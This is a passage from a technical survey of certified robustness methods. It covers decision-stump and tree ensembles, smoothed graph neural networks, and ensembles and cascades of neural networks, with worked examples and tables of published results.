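Exact vote shares remove sampling error and make the certificate deterministic, but the radius is still calculated from the vote share in the same way. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius that must hold for every classifier with the same vote share. In the example, the smoothed prediction stays the same for all changes up to a distance of about 0.70, so the certificate of 0.62 is too low even though the vote share is exact.

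Horváth and colleagues certified the same stump ensembles both ways to measure the effect of sampling. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for telling handwritten 1s from 5s, with $\sigma = 0.5$.

| ℓ2 distance | 100,000 samples | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| 1.0 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| 1.5 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 65.3 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 40.5 |

Exact calculation raised the average certified radius by about a third, from 1.627 to 2.161. It makes little difference up to a distance of 1.5, but sampling cannot certify anything beyond about 1.9 with 100,000 samples at this noise level.

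Computing vote shares exactly instead of estimating them by sampling barely increases the certified radius for ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all features. The noise is uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and the radius is $2\lambda(p - \tfrac12)$ for a vote share of $p$. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only $\lambda$, so slight uncertainty about $p$ reduces the radius very little. With $\lambda = 4$, the average certified radius was 3.456 with 100,000 samples and 3.467 with exact vote shares.

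### Training the stumps for noise

The improvements over earlier work are much larger. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) certifies stump ensembles without smoothing. The table compares its published results, in percent, with those of Horváth and colleagues.

| Dataset | ℓ2 distance | Earlier accuracy | Earlier certified | Smoothed accuracy | Smoothed certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
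| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 91.2 | 60.6 | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| Shoes | 0.4 | 75.5 | 51.5 | 91.0 | 84.5 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.8 | 95.6 | 63.4 | 99.2 | 96.3 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.8 | 86.3 | 23.0 | 96.3 | 89.6 |

Both the classifiers and the certificates differ, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement comes from the better certificate. The smoothed ensembles are also more accurate on unaltered inputs, and the choice of certificate does not affect that accuracy.

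Horváth and colleagues choose each stump's threshold and scores to fit noisy versions of the training examples, and again calculate the effect of the noise exactly. The smoothed results in the table also use boosting, which concentrates later training on examples that the ensemble does not yet classify with a large enough margin. Boosting raised certified accuracy on breast cancer from 75.2% to 82.5% but made no difference for 2s and 6s. On the image data, it increased training time from about 15 seconds to 9 or 10 minutes.

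Stumps fitted only to clean data can perform badly under noise. When classifying 2s and 6s at $\sigma = 4$, such an ensemble had an accuracy of 51.9% at every distance tested, as if it gave every image the same answer. Its average certified radius was 12.2, compared with 1.7 for the noise-trained ensemble, which classified 95.1% correctly. A useless classifier can therefore have the higher average radius, because no perturbation changes a constant answer.

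Training for uniform noise at $\lambda = 2$ put every threshold below −1 or above 1.9, outside the pixel range of 0 to 1. Each stump therefore gives the same score to every clean image, and so does the ensemble. Adding noise makes the images distinguishable, because a bright pixel crosses a high threshold more often than a dark pixel does. The smoothed classifier still classified 96.2% of the test images correctly.

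### Categorical features

Tables of personal or financial data often include categorical features, such as occupation, for which adding Gaussian noise makes no sense. Horváth and colleagues let the attacker change a limited number of these features to any value and also move the numerical features a limited distance.

The certifier calculates the maximum amount by which each categorical feature could lower the winner's total, adds up the largest of these amounts and shifts the distribution of totals down by that sum. Suppose the three-stump ensemble also has a categorical feature that contributes 0 points now but could contribute −1. After that change, "cat" needs 4 points from the other features. Only 13.4% of the noisy copies reach this total, so changing the category is enough to overturn the prediction.

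They tested this on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each figure below is the average of the two classes' certified accuracies, in percent, with each numerical feature scaled by its standard deviation.

| Features used | Categories changed | Distance 0 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical only | none | 74.9 | 42.4 | 14.5 |
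| Both | 0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 48.7 |
| Both | 1 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 34.3 |
| Both | 3 | 36.7 | 24.1 | 10.3 |

Including categories makes the classifier much less sensitive to numerical changes. But always predicting the same class would score 50% on this measure at any attack size, so the guarantees are weak once the attacker can change several categories.

The method extends to trees if no two trees test the same feature, because the outputs of trees that share a feature are not independent. The probability of reaching a leaf is then a product of interval probabilities, and the program adds one tree at a time instead of one feature at a time.

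### Verifying an ensemble without smoothing

Smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier, which may be less robust than the ensemble it comes from. In the three-stump example, an attacker has to lower one feature by 1 to change the original ensemble's prediction, but a change of about 0.70 is enough for the smoothed classifier. Direct verification looks for the smallest change that alters the original ensemble's prediction.

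For stumps, the difficulty of certification depends on the distance measure. Under ℓ∞ distance, the attacker can move every feature by the full amount at once. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) therefore gets exact results by finding the worst score within reach for each feature and adding these scores up. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance, the features share one budget, so the attacker has to choose which thresholds to cross. This is a knapsack problem, and *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* proves that exact verification is NP-complete for every finite $p > 0$. It also offers a faster method that is sound but not exact. The exact ℓ2 radius without noise is thus hard to compute in general, even though the exact vote share of the same stumps under Gaussian noise is easy to compute.

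A single tree is easy to verify. Each leaf corresponds to a box, the set of inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measures the distance from the input to the box of every leaf with a different class and takes the smallest. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

With many trees, even finding an input that the ensemble assigns to a given class can be hard. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves this with 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three conditions. The proof turns each of $m$ clauses into a tree that returns 1 if the clause holds and $-m$ if it fails. The trees' outputs sum to $m$ if all the clauses hold and to at most −1 otherwise, so finding an input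 with a positive sum solves the 3-SAT problem.

### Searching for compatible leaves

One exact method uses mixed-integer linear programming to find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Yes-or-no variables can represent the branches that the perturbed input takes, and a solver searches over their combinations. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

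Chen and colleagues describe the same search as a graph problem. Each leaf that the attacker can reach becomes a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. An attack sends the input to one leaf in each tree, so these leaves must form a clique, a group in which every leaf is joined to every other.

The converse also holds, because if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point. This is not always true of other shapes, such as discs. The inputs an attacker can reach within a given ℓ∞ distance also form a box, so the shared point can lie among them. The certifier therefore only has to find the clique with the most damaging total score.

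For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, this takes time of order

$$\min\{\,n^K,\ (2Kn)^d\,\}.$$

The search is manageable with very few trees or very few features. With hundreds of both, Chen and colleagues settle for a lower bound on the radius. The simplest bound adds up the worst reachable leaf value from each tree, even if no single input could reach all those leaves. Their method first finds the compatible leaf combinations within small groups of trees, then adds up the worst case from each group. Merging the groups tightens the bound, and the user can stop at any time and keep a sound certificate. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes the method as using a ten-step binary search to find the largest attack size it can certify.

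This method certified 78% of MNIST test images against ℓ∞ changes of 0.2, for an ensemble of 200 boosted trees trained to resist attacks. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the mixed-integer program.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grew exponentially with model size. Verification took from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify but were less robust than random forests, which combine trees trained separately on random samples of the data.

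### Keeping thresholds apart

Much of the difficulty comes from trees that test the same feature. Suppose three trees test feature 1, with thresholds at 10, 12 and 17, and all vote for the same class when its value is 11. The attacker can change the value by up to 2. Lowering it past 10 switches the first vote and raising it past 12 switches the second, but no change does both. A certifier that checked each tree separately would find two vulnerable votes and could not certify the majority, although no allowed change can overturn it.

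*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) avoids such conflicts by restricting the ensemble. In a large-spread ensemble, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than $2k$ apart, where $k$ is the size of the largest attack to be certified. The thresholds 12 and 17 meet this condition for $k = 2$, because no value is within 2 of both. Each feature can then help the attacker against at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never interfere.

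For majority voting, the certifier finds the smallest change that switches each tree's vote and sorts these changes by size. Suppose five trees agree and the attacker can switch them by changing separate features by 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The attacker must switch three votes to overturn the majority, and the three smallest changes have a combined ℓ1 size of 5, an ℓ2 size of $\sqrt{1+4+4} = 3$ and an ℓ∞ size of 2. If the thresholds are far enough apart, these are the exact sizes of the smallest successful attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd sort and add perturbation sizes in the same way for base classifiers trained on disjoint data. With $N$ nodes and $m$ trees, the calculation takes on the order of $N + m\log m$ steps.

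Ordinary training does not produce such ensembles. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees had thresholds too close together. Their algorithm trains more trees than it needs, picks those with the fewest conflicts and pushes the remaining conflicting thresholds apart. The table shows the effect, in percent, for 101 trees at the largest ℓ∞ change tested. A range means that the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some inputs.

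| Dataset | Change | Forest accuracy | Large-spread accuracy | Forest certified | Large-spread certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (two classes) | 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 50–52 | 89 |
| MNIST (2s and 6s) | 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |

On the images, the restriction lowers accuracy only slightly and greatly increases robustness, because widely spaced thresholds make it harder for one change to affect several trees. On Webspam, it lowers accuracy by nine points and raises certified accuracy by one. Smaller attacks require less spacing. When the thresholds are spaced for the smallest attack tested, the restriction still lowers accuracy by nine points on the malware data and three on Webspam, but does not lower it on the images.

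Verifying the large-spread ensemble on the whole MNIST test set took 129 seconds. With a limit of one minute per image, SILVA, an existing exact verifier, took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 190 images undecided. With a limit of ten minutes, it still could not decide 166 of them. Training uses up some of the time saved, taking up to half an hour on Webspam.

### Boosted large-spread ensembles

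In boosted ensembles, each tree returns a score instead of a vote, so an attacker may gain more from a tree by changing the input more, and sorting the trees no longer finds the best attack. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, show that exact verification of large-spread boosted ensembles still takes only linear time for ℓ∞ distance. Attacking one tree doesn't reduce the budget for attacking the others, so the certifier picks the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree.

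For other distances the problem is NP-hard even with widely spaced thresholds. The proof uses stumps on separate features, where the number of points an attacker gains by crossing a threshold equals the perturbation needed to cross it, apart from a small fraction. An attacker limited to a total perturbation of $G$ can gain $G$ points only if some of these amounts add up to exactly $G$, and finding such a subset is the NP-hard subset-sum problem.

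In practice, a knapsack table works well. If the attacker can change at most $k$ features, the table needs one row per tree and $k+1$ columns, and each entry records the attacker's largest gain so far. EnsembleCert uses a similar table for votes. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 distance, the certifier must convert fractional distances to whole numbers. Rounding the distances down and the budget up keeps the certificate sound, though not always exact.

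If an attacker can set any $k$ features to any value, no spacing is wide enough, so the trees cannot share features. Even so, accuracy fell by at most one point on the image data and from 99% to 96% on Webspam. On MNIST 2s and 6s, the restricted ensemble had a certified accuracy of 96% against changes to three pixels. For the ordinary ensemble, verification within the time limit showed only that certified accuracy was between 23% and 65%. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the restricted ensemble had a lower certified accuracy than the ordinary one at the largest ℓ1 distance tested, 66% compared with 72%.

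Calzavara and colleagues also compared verification times for ensembles of equal size, using 500 test inputs. On Webspam, when the attacker could change up to three features, a mixed-integer program took 902 seconds and large-spread verification took 2. For ℓ∞ changes on Fashion-MNIST, SILVA took 3,448 seconds and large-spread verification took 4. On MNIST, SILVA was as fast or faster. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, with up to 125 trees of at most 32 leaves each, large-spread verification took less than a second per input and was from about 10 to more than 400 times faster than the general methods.

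The largest ℓ∞ change in these experiments was 0.03, on MNIST, far below the 0.2 that Chen and colleagues certified. Covering changes of up to 0.2 would require thresholds more than 0.4 apart. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, at most three trees could then test the same pixel, so an accurate ensemble would have to spread its trees over many pixels.

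## Smoothed graph neural networks with known message passing

A graph neural network classifies nodes linked by edges, such as papers linked by citations or accounts linked by payments. Each node starts with its own features, such as the words in a paper. In each layer, every node combines its current values with messages containing its neighbours' current values. After two layers, a node's prediction can depend only on nodes up to two edges away.

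The attacker controls several nodes at test time and can give them any features, but cannot change the edges. The certified radius is the number of such nodes that provably cannot change the prediction for a chosen target node.

### The graph as one long vector

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, apply randomized smoothing to a graph by writing it as a list of zeros and ones. The list has an entry for every feature of every node and an entry for every pair of nodes, which is 1 if an edge joins them. They flip entries at random, with separate probabilities for zeros and ones because most entries are 0. Flipping every entry with a probability of 1% would give each paper in the citation graph Cora-ML about 28 random links, whereas the average paper has about six.

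As with images, the certificate takes the worst case over all classifiers with the same vote share. It holds for any graph network and covers changes to edges as well as features. The bound depends on how many entries the attacker adds and deletes, but not on where they are, so it is quick to compute: one calculation covers every altered graph with the same number of additions and deletions. However, a changed word in a paper ten citations away counts as much as one in the target paper, although it cannot affect a two-layer network's prediction for the target.

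Such a certificate also covers far fewer changes than an attacker who controls a whole node could make. Each paper in Cora-ML has 2,879 features, but Bojchevski and colleagues report that the radii they can certify are typically below 100 entries.

### Intercepting the messages

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2022) deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and masks each node with probability $p_a$, replacing all its features with a fixed placeholder. The network classifies the target node in thousands of these randomized graphs, and each result counts as one vote. The gray-box certificate uses the fact that, in this architecture, an altered node can affect a vote only if it is unmasked and a path of undeleted edges leads from it to the target, with no more edges than the network has layers.

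Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one altered node gets a message through. Suppose we apply the same random deletions and masks to the clean graph $G$ and the altered graph $G'$. If no altered message arrives, the network has the same information about the target in both cases and gives the same answer. The two votes can therefore differ in at most a share $\Delta$ of the draws, so for every class $y$

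$$|p_y(G) - p_y(G')| \le \Delta.$$

In the worst case, all these votes move from the winner to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if $\Delta$ is less than half the gap between their vote shares. Partition voting has a similar limit of half the vote gap.

A path with $\ell$ edges survives with probability $(1-p_d)^\ell$. For an attacker at node $w$ who can reach the target along the paths in a set $P_w$, this gives

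$$\Delta_w \le (1-p_a)\Big[1 - \prod_{q \in P_w}\big(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\big)\Big],$$

where $|q|$ is the number of edges in path $q$.

Suppose $p_d = 0.7$, there is no masking, and one attacker is two edges away. If a single path connects them, the message arrives with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If the winner has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 30%, the prediction is safe because 0.09 is less than half the gap, which is 0.15. With two separate paths, the probability rises to 0.17 and the certificate fails.

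A black-box certificate for the same smoothed classifier could not cover even the attacker with one path. Deleting edges leaves the attacker's features in the input, and an unknown base classifier might use those features without the edges. Knowing that information travels only along edges rules out such classifiers.

### Several attackers

The certifier does not know which nodes the attacker controls, so it must assume the most dangerous choice. For $\rho$ attackers, Scholten and colleagues take the $\rho$ nodes with the highest individual probabilities and use

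$$\Delta \le 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\rho}(1-\Delta_i).$$

Even a unanimous vote cannot certify a prediction once this bound reaches one half. The table shows the most attackers the certificates could cover if the vote is unanimous and each attacker has only one path to the target.

| Smoothing | Black-box | Gray-box, attackers next to the target | Gray-box, attackers two edges away |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_d = 0.7$, no masking | 0 | 1 | 7 |
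| No deletion, $p_a = 0.794$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $p_d = 0.31$, $p_a = 0.794$ | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Masking hides a node's features from any classifier, so it also supports a black-box certificate. Knowing the architecture doesn't improve the certificate in the second row because every message from an unmasked attacker arrives. It would help if fewer than four nodes could reach the target. In a graph without edges, the gray-box certificate covers any number of attackers other than the target, while the black-box certificate still covers three.

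The formula is conservative because it treats paths as independent. Paths that share an edge all fail if that edge is deleted, so the chance that at least one survives is lower than the formula gives. If $p_d = 0.7$ and three attackers can reach the target only through the same neighbour, the true probability is 19.7% and the bound is 24.6%. Calculating the exact probability can require checking every combination of paths, but it is easy if the nodes that can reach the target form a tree, as they do for a quarter of the nodes in Cora-ML. The improvement may be small in practice, because the worst attackers are on separate branches, where the bound is already good.

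### Accuracy and computing time

Scholten and colleagues tested four kinds of two-layer network on three citation graphs: Cora-ML (2,810 papers), Citeseer (2,110) and PubMed (19,717). They kept the test papers out of the training graph because a network could otherwise memorise its predictions for those papers and look perfectly robust without using their neighbours.

A smoothed graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, classified 79% of the Cora-ML test papers correctly with the settings in the table's last row. An unsmoothed one scores about 80%. The certificates were stronger against attackers farther from the target. For attackers two edges away, combining deletion with masking gave the best tradeoff between accuracy and robustness on Cora-ML and Citeseer, while deletion alone did best on PubMed. On ogbn-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers, a smoothed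 network got only 53% right.

To compare their method with Bojchevski and colleagues', they divided the number of feature changes that the older certificate covers by the number of features per node. The gray-box certificate covered far more nodes. But most of this difference comes from masking whole nodes instead of flipping single features, a change that does not require knowing the architecture. The table better shows the benefit of knowing the architecture, because both certificates in it apply to the same smoothed classifier.

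Certification on Cora-ML took 17 seconds with 2,000 random graphs, plus 8 seconds of preparation, compared with up to 25 minutes for the black-box method with a million graphs. The gray-box method is faster because it needs fewer samples. $\Delta$ limits the radius however large the majority is, so estimating the vote shares more precisely soon stops helping. A black-box certificate based on masking has a similar limit, so little of the difference in speed comes from the gray-box knowledge.

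Using that knowledge nevertheless takes little computation, because $\Delta$ depends on the graph, the number of layers and the two smoothing probabilities, but not on the learned parameters. One can calculate it before training and reuse it for any message-passing network with the same number of layers. White-box certificates are usually less general. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) notes that most existing ones focus on one architecture, graph convolutional networks.

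The main computation is listing the paths, which can become slow in deep networks or dense graphs. If every node has six neighbours, up to 30 two-edge paths and up to 3,750 five-edge paths can lead to a target.

### Where the gain disappears

Deleting edges does not help against an attacker who controls the target, because the target's own features reach the prediction without crossing an edge. Only masking can hide these features, and that makes the target harder to classify. The network with 79% accuracy avoids this problem by also using the target's unmasked features, so its certificate holds only if the attacker does not control the target.

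An attacker with many paths to the target is almost as dangerous. With $p_d = 0.7$ and no masking, an attacker two edges away who shares eight neighbours with the target gets a message through 53% of the time, so no vote margin is large enough to certify the prediction. Removing edges before smoothing reduces this risk. Scholten and colleagues pruned the Cora-ML graph from 15,962 directed edges to 14,606 and obtained significantly stronger certificates while accuracy stayed at 80%. The guarantee assumes that the attacker acts after the pruning and cannot influence it.

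The certificate also requires the graph's structure to be known, because an attacker who can add edges can create new paths that the calculation would miss. It does not apply to networks in which every node receives information directly from all the others, as in some graph transformers.

If the attacker can change only a limited number of features in each node, masking hides more than necessary. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues instead add noise to the features of randomly selected nodes (*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, 2023). They tested this on Cora-ML against an attacker who controls one node and can delete up to 40 of its features. Their method gave better combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy than masking whole nodes or adding noise to every node.

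### Attackers who add nodes

In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) extend the message-interception bound to attackers who insert new nodes, each with a limited number of edges. They randomly delete edges and nodes, and calculate how many of 100 target predictions a single altered graph could change. Computing this number exactly is NP-hard, so they solve a relaxed linear program that may underestimate robustness but never overestimates it.

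On Citeseer, with 140 inserted nodes of up to four edges each, this collective certificate guaranteed 81.2% of the targets and took about a minute to solve. The earlier certificate from *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), which considers each target separately, guaranteed none. Lai and colleagues deleted 90% of edges and 80% of nodes, so a message along one edge arrived only 2% of the time. An attacker therefore needs 35 direct links to overturn a unanimous prediction. The 560 available links are enough to do this to any one target, but to only 16 targets in total. By this rough count, 84% of targets would remain safe, which is close to the reported figure.

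For 20 inserted nodes, the separate certificates guaranteed all the targets, while the collective certificate guaranteed 97% because its relaxation loses some precision. Both apply to the same smoothed classifier, so one can use whichever is stronger without drawing more samples.

### Voting over subgraphs

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) replaces random deletion with a fixed division of the graph. It treats each edge as two one-way edges and uses a hash function to assign every node to one of many subgraphs. Each subgraph contains only the outgoing edges of its assigned nodes. An altered node can therefore send messages in only one subgraph and change at most one vote on any other node, however many neighbours it has. This certificate also uses message passing but needs no sampling and has no chance of error. It covers changes to nodes, edges and features together, and Li and Wang applied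 it to a shopping graph with 2 million nodes and 51 million edges.

The reported certified accuracy is about 70% for attacks with 200 changes. Certifying that many changes requires half the vote gap to reach 200, which is possible only with at least 400 subgraphs. A target with six neighbours then receives messages from them in at most six subgraphs, and the other votes depend on its own features alone. A network that ignored all edges would be immune to any number of altered neighbours, so a large certificate is useful only if the classifier is more accurate than such a network.

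*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* applies this test to a related method for corrupted training data from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025). It finds that the method's guarantees against changed edges are weaker than those of a network that ignores edges. To address this, it adds artificial edges to each sparse part before training, between nodes that probably belong to the same class. This typically restores accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

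### Repairing the noisy graphs

Better base classifiers have also improved black-box graph certificates. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repairs each noisy graph before classification by adding and removing edges according to how well the nodes' features match. It also discards votes in which the network has low confidence. On Citeseer, these changes raised certified accuracy against up to 20 inserted edges from 14.7% to 72.6% and increased running time by less than 1%. The repair step counts as part of the base classifier, so existing black-box certificates still apply. Lai and colleagues prove a new certificate that accounts for the discarded votes.

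Their guarantees cover changes to edges but not to features. Adding this repair step to message-interception smoothing would invalidate the smoothing certificate, because an attacker could choose features that make the repair reconnect an altered node to the target.

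## Ensembles of networks that each carry their own certificate

An ensemble can combine neural networks that each have their own certifier. For a given input and attack size, each network outputs a class, and its certifier outputs whether it can certify that prediction. The certifiers may use the networks' parameters, but an ensemble certificate that relies only on these outputs still uses the networks as black boxes.

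### Voting over certificates

If more than half of the networks certify the same class at the same attack size, that class wins the vote under every attack of that size, because no such attack can change those networks' votes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves this and discusses it for committees of language models acting as judges. The theorem takes each model's robustness as given.

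The winner does not always need a majority. With equal votes, a rule from Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, certifies the winning class if

$$a > u + b_j \quad \text{for every rival class } j,$$

where $a$ networks certify the winner, $b_j$ networks certify class $j$, and $u$ networks have no certificate, whatever they predict. An attack cannot take the winner below $a$ votes or lift class $j$ above $u + b_j$. Suppose three of seven networks certify "cat", three others certify "dog", "fox" and "horse", and the last has no certificate. No rival can get more than two votes, so three votes are enough for "cat".

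Suppose five networks agree on "cat" and certify distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Three certify at least 0.3, so the majority vote stays "cat" for any change to the input up to that distance. The distances can't be added together the way label flips can in Mohgaonkar and colleagues' ensembles, because every network receives the same altered input.

### Networks that fail in different places

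The voting rule, like a certifier that checks decision trees one at a time, can fail to certify a safe prediction if fooling different networks requires opposite changes to the input. Suppose three networks classify an image as "cat". The first never changes its answer, the second switches to "dog" only if the image becomes brighter, and the third only if it becomes darker. Only the first network has a certificate, so $a = 1$ and $u = 2$, and the rule cannot certify the ensemble's prediction, although the attacker can change at most one vote.

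No rule could certify this vote from the networks' classes and yes-or-no answers alone. If the second and third networks both failed on brighter images, they could still return these same outputs, and the attack would succeed. The certifier has to analyse the networks together to find out whether they fail on the same perturbations.

When three networks agree, checking each pair is enough. If no permitted perturbation changes both votes in any pair, at most one vote can change. With eleven networks, there are 462 groups of six to check, although a single program could in principle search them all at once. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) uses queries of this kind to choose which networks to combine. A formal verifier searches for inputs on which several networks err together, and each network is scored by how rarely it shares its errors with the others.

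A probabilistic argument also supports using networks that fail in different places. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if an attack succeeds against each network independently, its chance of fooling a majority falls exponentially with the number of networks. If the attack fools any one network 20% of the time, it fools a majority of three 10.4% of the time and a majority of eleven 1.2% of the time. This result is not a certificate, because an attacker who knows all the networks can search for a perturbation that fools many of them at once.

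### Certifying several networks as one

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) jointly analyzes the networks in ensembles that average their networks' class scores. Such an ensemble is one large network whose final layer computes the average, so any certifier for single networks applies to it.

The resulting certificate also covers a second kind of ensemble, which returns a class only if all its networks agree and otherwise rejects the input. If every network scored the same wrong class above the right one, their average would too. So when no attack can change the class the average predicts, no attack can make all the networks agree on a wrong class. An attack may still cause a rejection, which Jonas and Evans count as safe.

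A unanimity ensemble can also be certified simply, by checking each network separately. If at least one network is certified to predict the correct class, the ensemble cannot output a wrong class, because all the networks would have to agree on it.

Jonas and Evans compared the two approaches on MNIST digits, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. They trained each network to resist attacks on images of only some digits and used a relaxed certifier that is sound but not exact. The table gives the percentage of test images certified.

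| Networks | Digits each network protects | Unanimity, checked separately | Average, certified jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 85.4 | 85.6 |

Joint certification added at most 1.2 percentage points in any ensemble, so most of the improvement over the single network came from dividing the digits among several networks. Part of the improvement may come from size, since the ten networks have ten times as many parameters as the single one, and Jonas and Evans did not test a larger single network. Averaging the ten networks also reduced the error rate on unaltered images to 1.5%, from 5.0% for the single network. The unanimity version got 0.1% wrong but rejected 9.7%.

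When five networks voted by majority, certifying each one separately certified the vote on almost no test images. This method requires three networks to be certified on the same image, but only one of the five had learned to be robust on any given digit.

The joint certificate does not help here, because averaging and voting can disagree. If two networks score "dog" slightly above "cat" and a third scores "cat" far above "dog", averaging gives "cat" but the majority vote is "dog". Jonas and Evans showed that joint analysis works for averages and unanimity, but they did not jointly certify a majority vote like the one in the brightness example.

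They also tried exact verification by mixed-integer programming on two small networks without convolutional layers. The verifier finished within 240 seconds for more than 90% of 100 test images. At every ℓ1 distance, it certified more images for the average of the two than for either network alone. But these networks were fragile, with robust accuracies of only 23% and 28% against ℓ∞ changes of 0.02. Larger or more robust networks took too long to verify.

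The difficulty comes from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says the verifier's running time grows exponentially with the number of units that an attack could switch between these two states. If three networks have 20 such units each, checking them separately involves at most about 3 million combinations of states, while checking them jointly involves up to $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that mixed-integer methods can handle at most a few thousand ReLU units. In a joint analysis, that limit applies to the total across all the networks.

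Relaxed methods can still capture some of the benefit. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) bounds each network's margin, the winning class's lead over a rival, from below by a linear function of the input, then adds these functions. Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ between −1 and 1 leaves one network with a margin of at least $1 + 2\delta$ and another with at least $1 - 2\delta$. Either bound can fall to −1, so neither network has a certificate. The average of the two bounds is always 1, so an ensemble that averages the networks has one. Equal weights may not cancel the weaknesses of a few networks this well, so the method searches for the best weights.

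### False guarantees from cascades

A cascade runs its networks in a fixed order and returns the first prediction that comes with a certificate, or the last network's prediction if none does. The cascade's prediction counts as certified whenever at least one network's does. Mangal and colleagues proved that the cascade's certificate can be false even if every network's own certificate is sound.

The counterexample needs only two networks. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the attacker can change it by up to 1. The first network outputs "dog" if $x$ is above −0.5 and "cat" otherwise. The second always outputs "cat".

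At $x = 0$, the first network has no certificate, because a change of 0.5 can alter its answer. The second has one, so the cascade returns "cat" and marks the prediction as safe. If the attacker raises $x$ to 0.8, the first network's boundary is 1.3 away, so that network certifies "dog" and the cascade returns it without using the second network.

Both networks' certificates are correct. The second network still outputs "cat", but its certificate cannot guarantee that the cascade will use that answer, because an earlier network's answer can take precedence. One certificate is enough in a unanimity ensemble, which cannot output a different label unless every network, including the certified one, outputs that label.

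Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack on cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues had published in 2018. The attack looks for a network that disagrees with the cascade's answer, then searches for a small perturbation that gives this network a certificate while leaving all earlier networks without one. For the last network, a wrong answer is enough, since the cascade uses that network by default. Running the real certifiers inside the search was slow, so the attack mostly used the gaps between class scores instead.

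The table shows some of the results, in percent. A broken claim is an image that the cascade classified correctly and claimed to certify, but for which the attack succeeded.

| Dataset | Attack size | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | Claims broken | Cascade accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.1 | 95.54 | 96.33 | 88.71 | 11.17 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56.21 | 65.41 | 88.87 | 7.67 |
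| MNIST | ℓ2 1.58 | 43.52 | 75.58 | 44.72 | 43.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 10.47 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 36/255 | 50.26 | 58.72 | 2.70 | 57.17 |

Across all 15 settings, the attack broke between 2.70% and 88.87% of the claims. These are minimum failure rates, because the attack can miss perturbations. In the second MNIST setting, using the real certifiers in the search lowered the cascade's accuracy further, from 7.67% to 4.93%.

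In Mangal and colleagues' experiments, a cascade's accuracy under attack was below the certified accuracy of its best network in seven of the eight MNIST settings but in none of the seven CIFAR-10 settings. These results do not support their statement that this is almost always the case. The CIFAR-10 cascades may still be less robust than their best networks, since a stronger attack could lower the cascades' accuracy further.

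*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) analyses a cascade of classifiers that may abstain, and bounds the rate of errors caused by attacks, averaged over the data. Such a bound can hold even when a certificate for a particular input is false, so the counterexample does not contradict it.

### Why sound voting has not helped much

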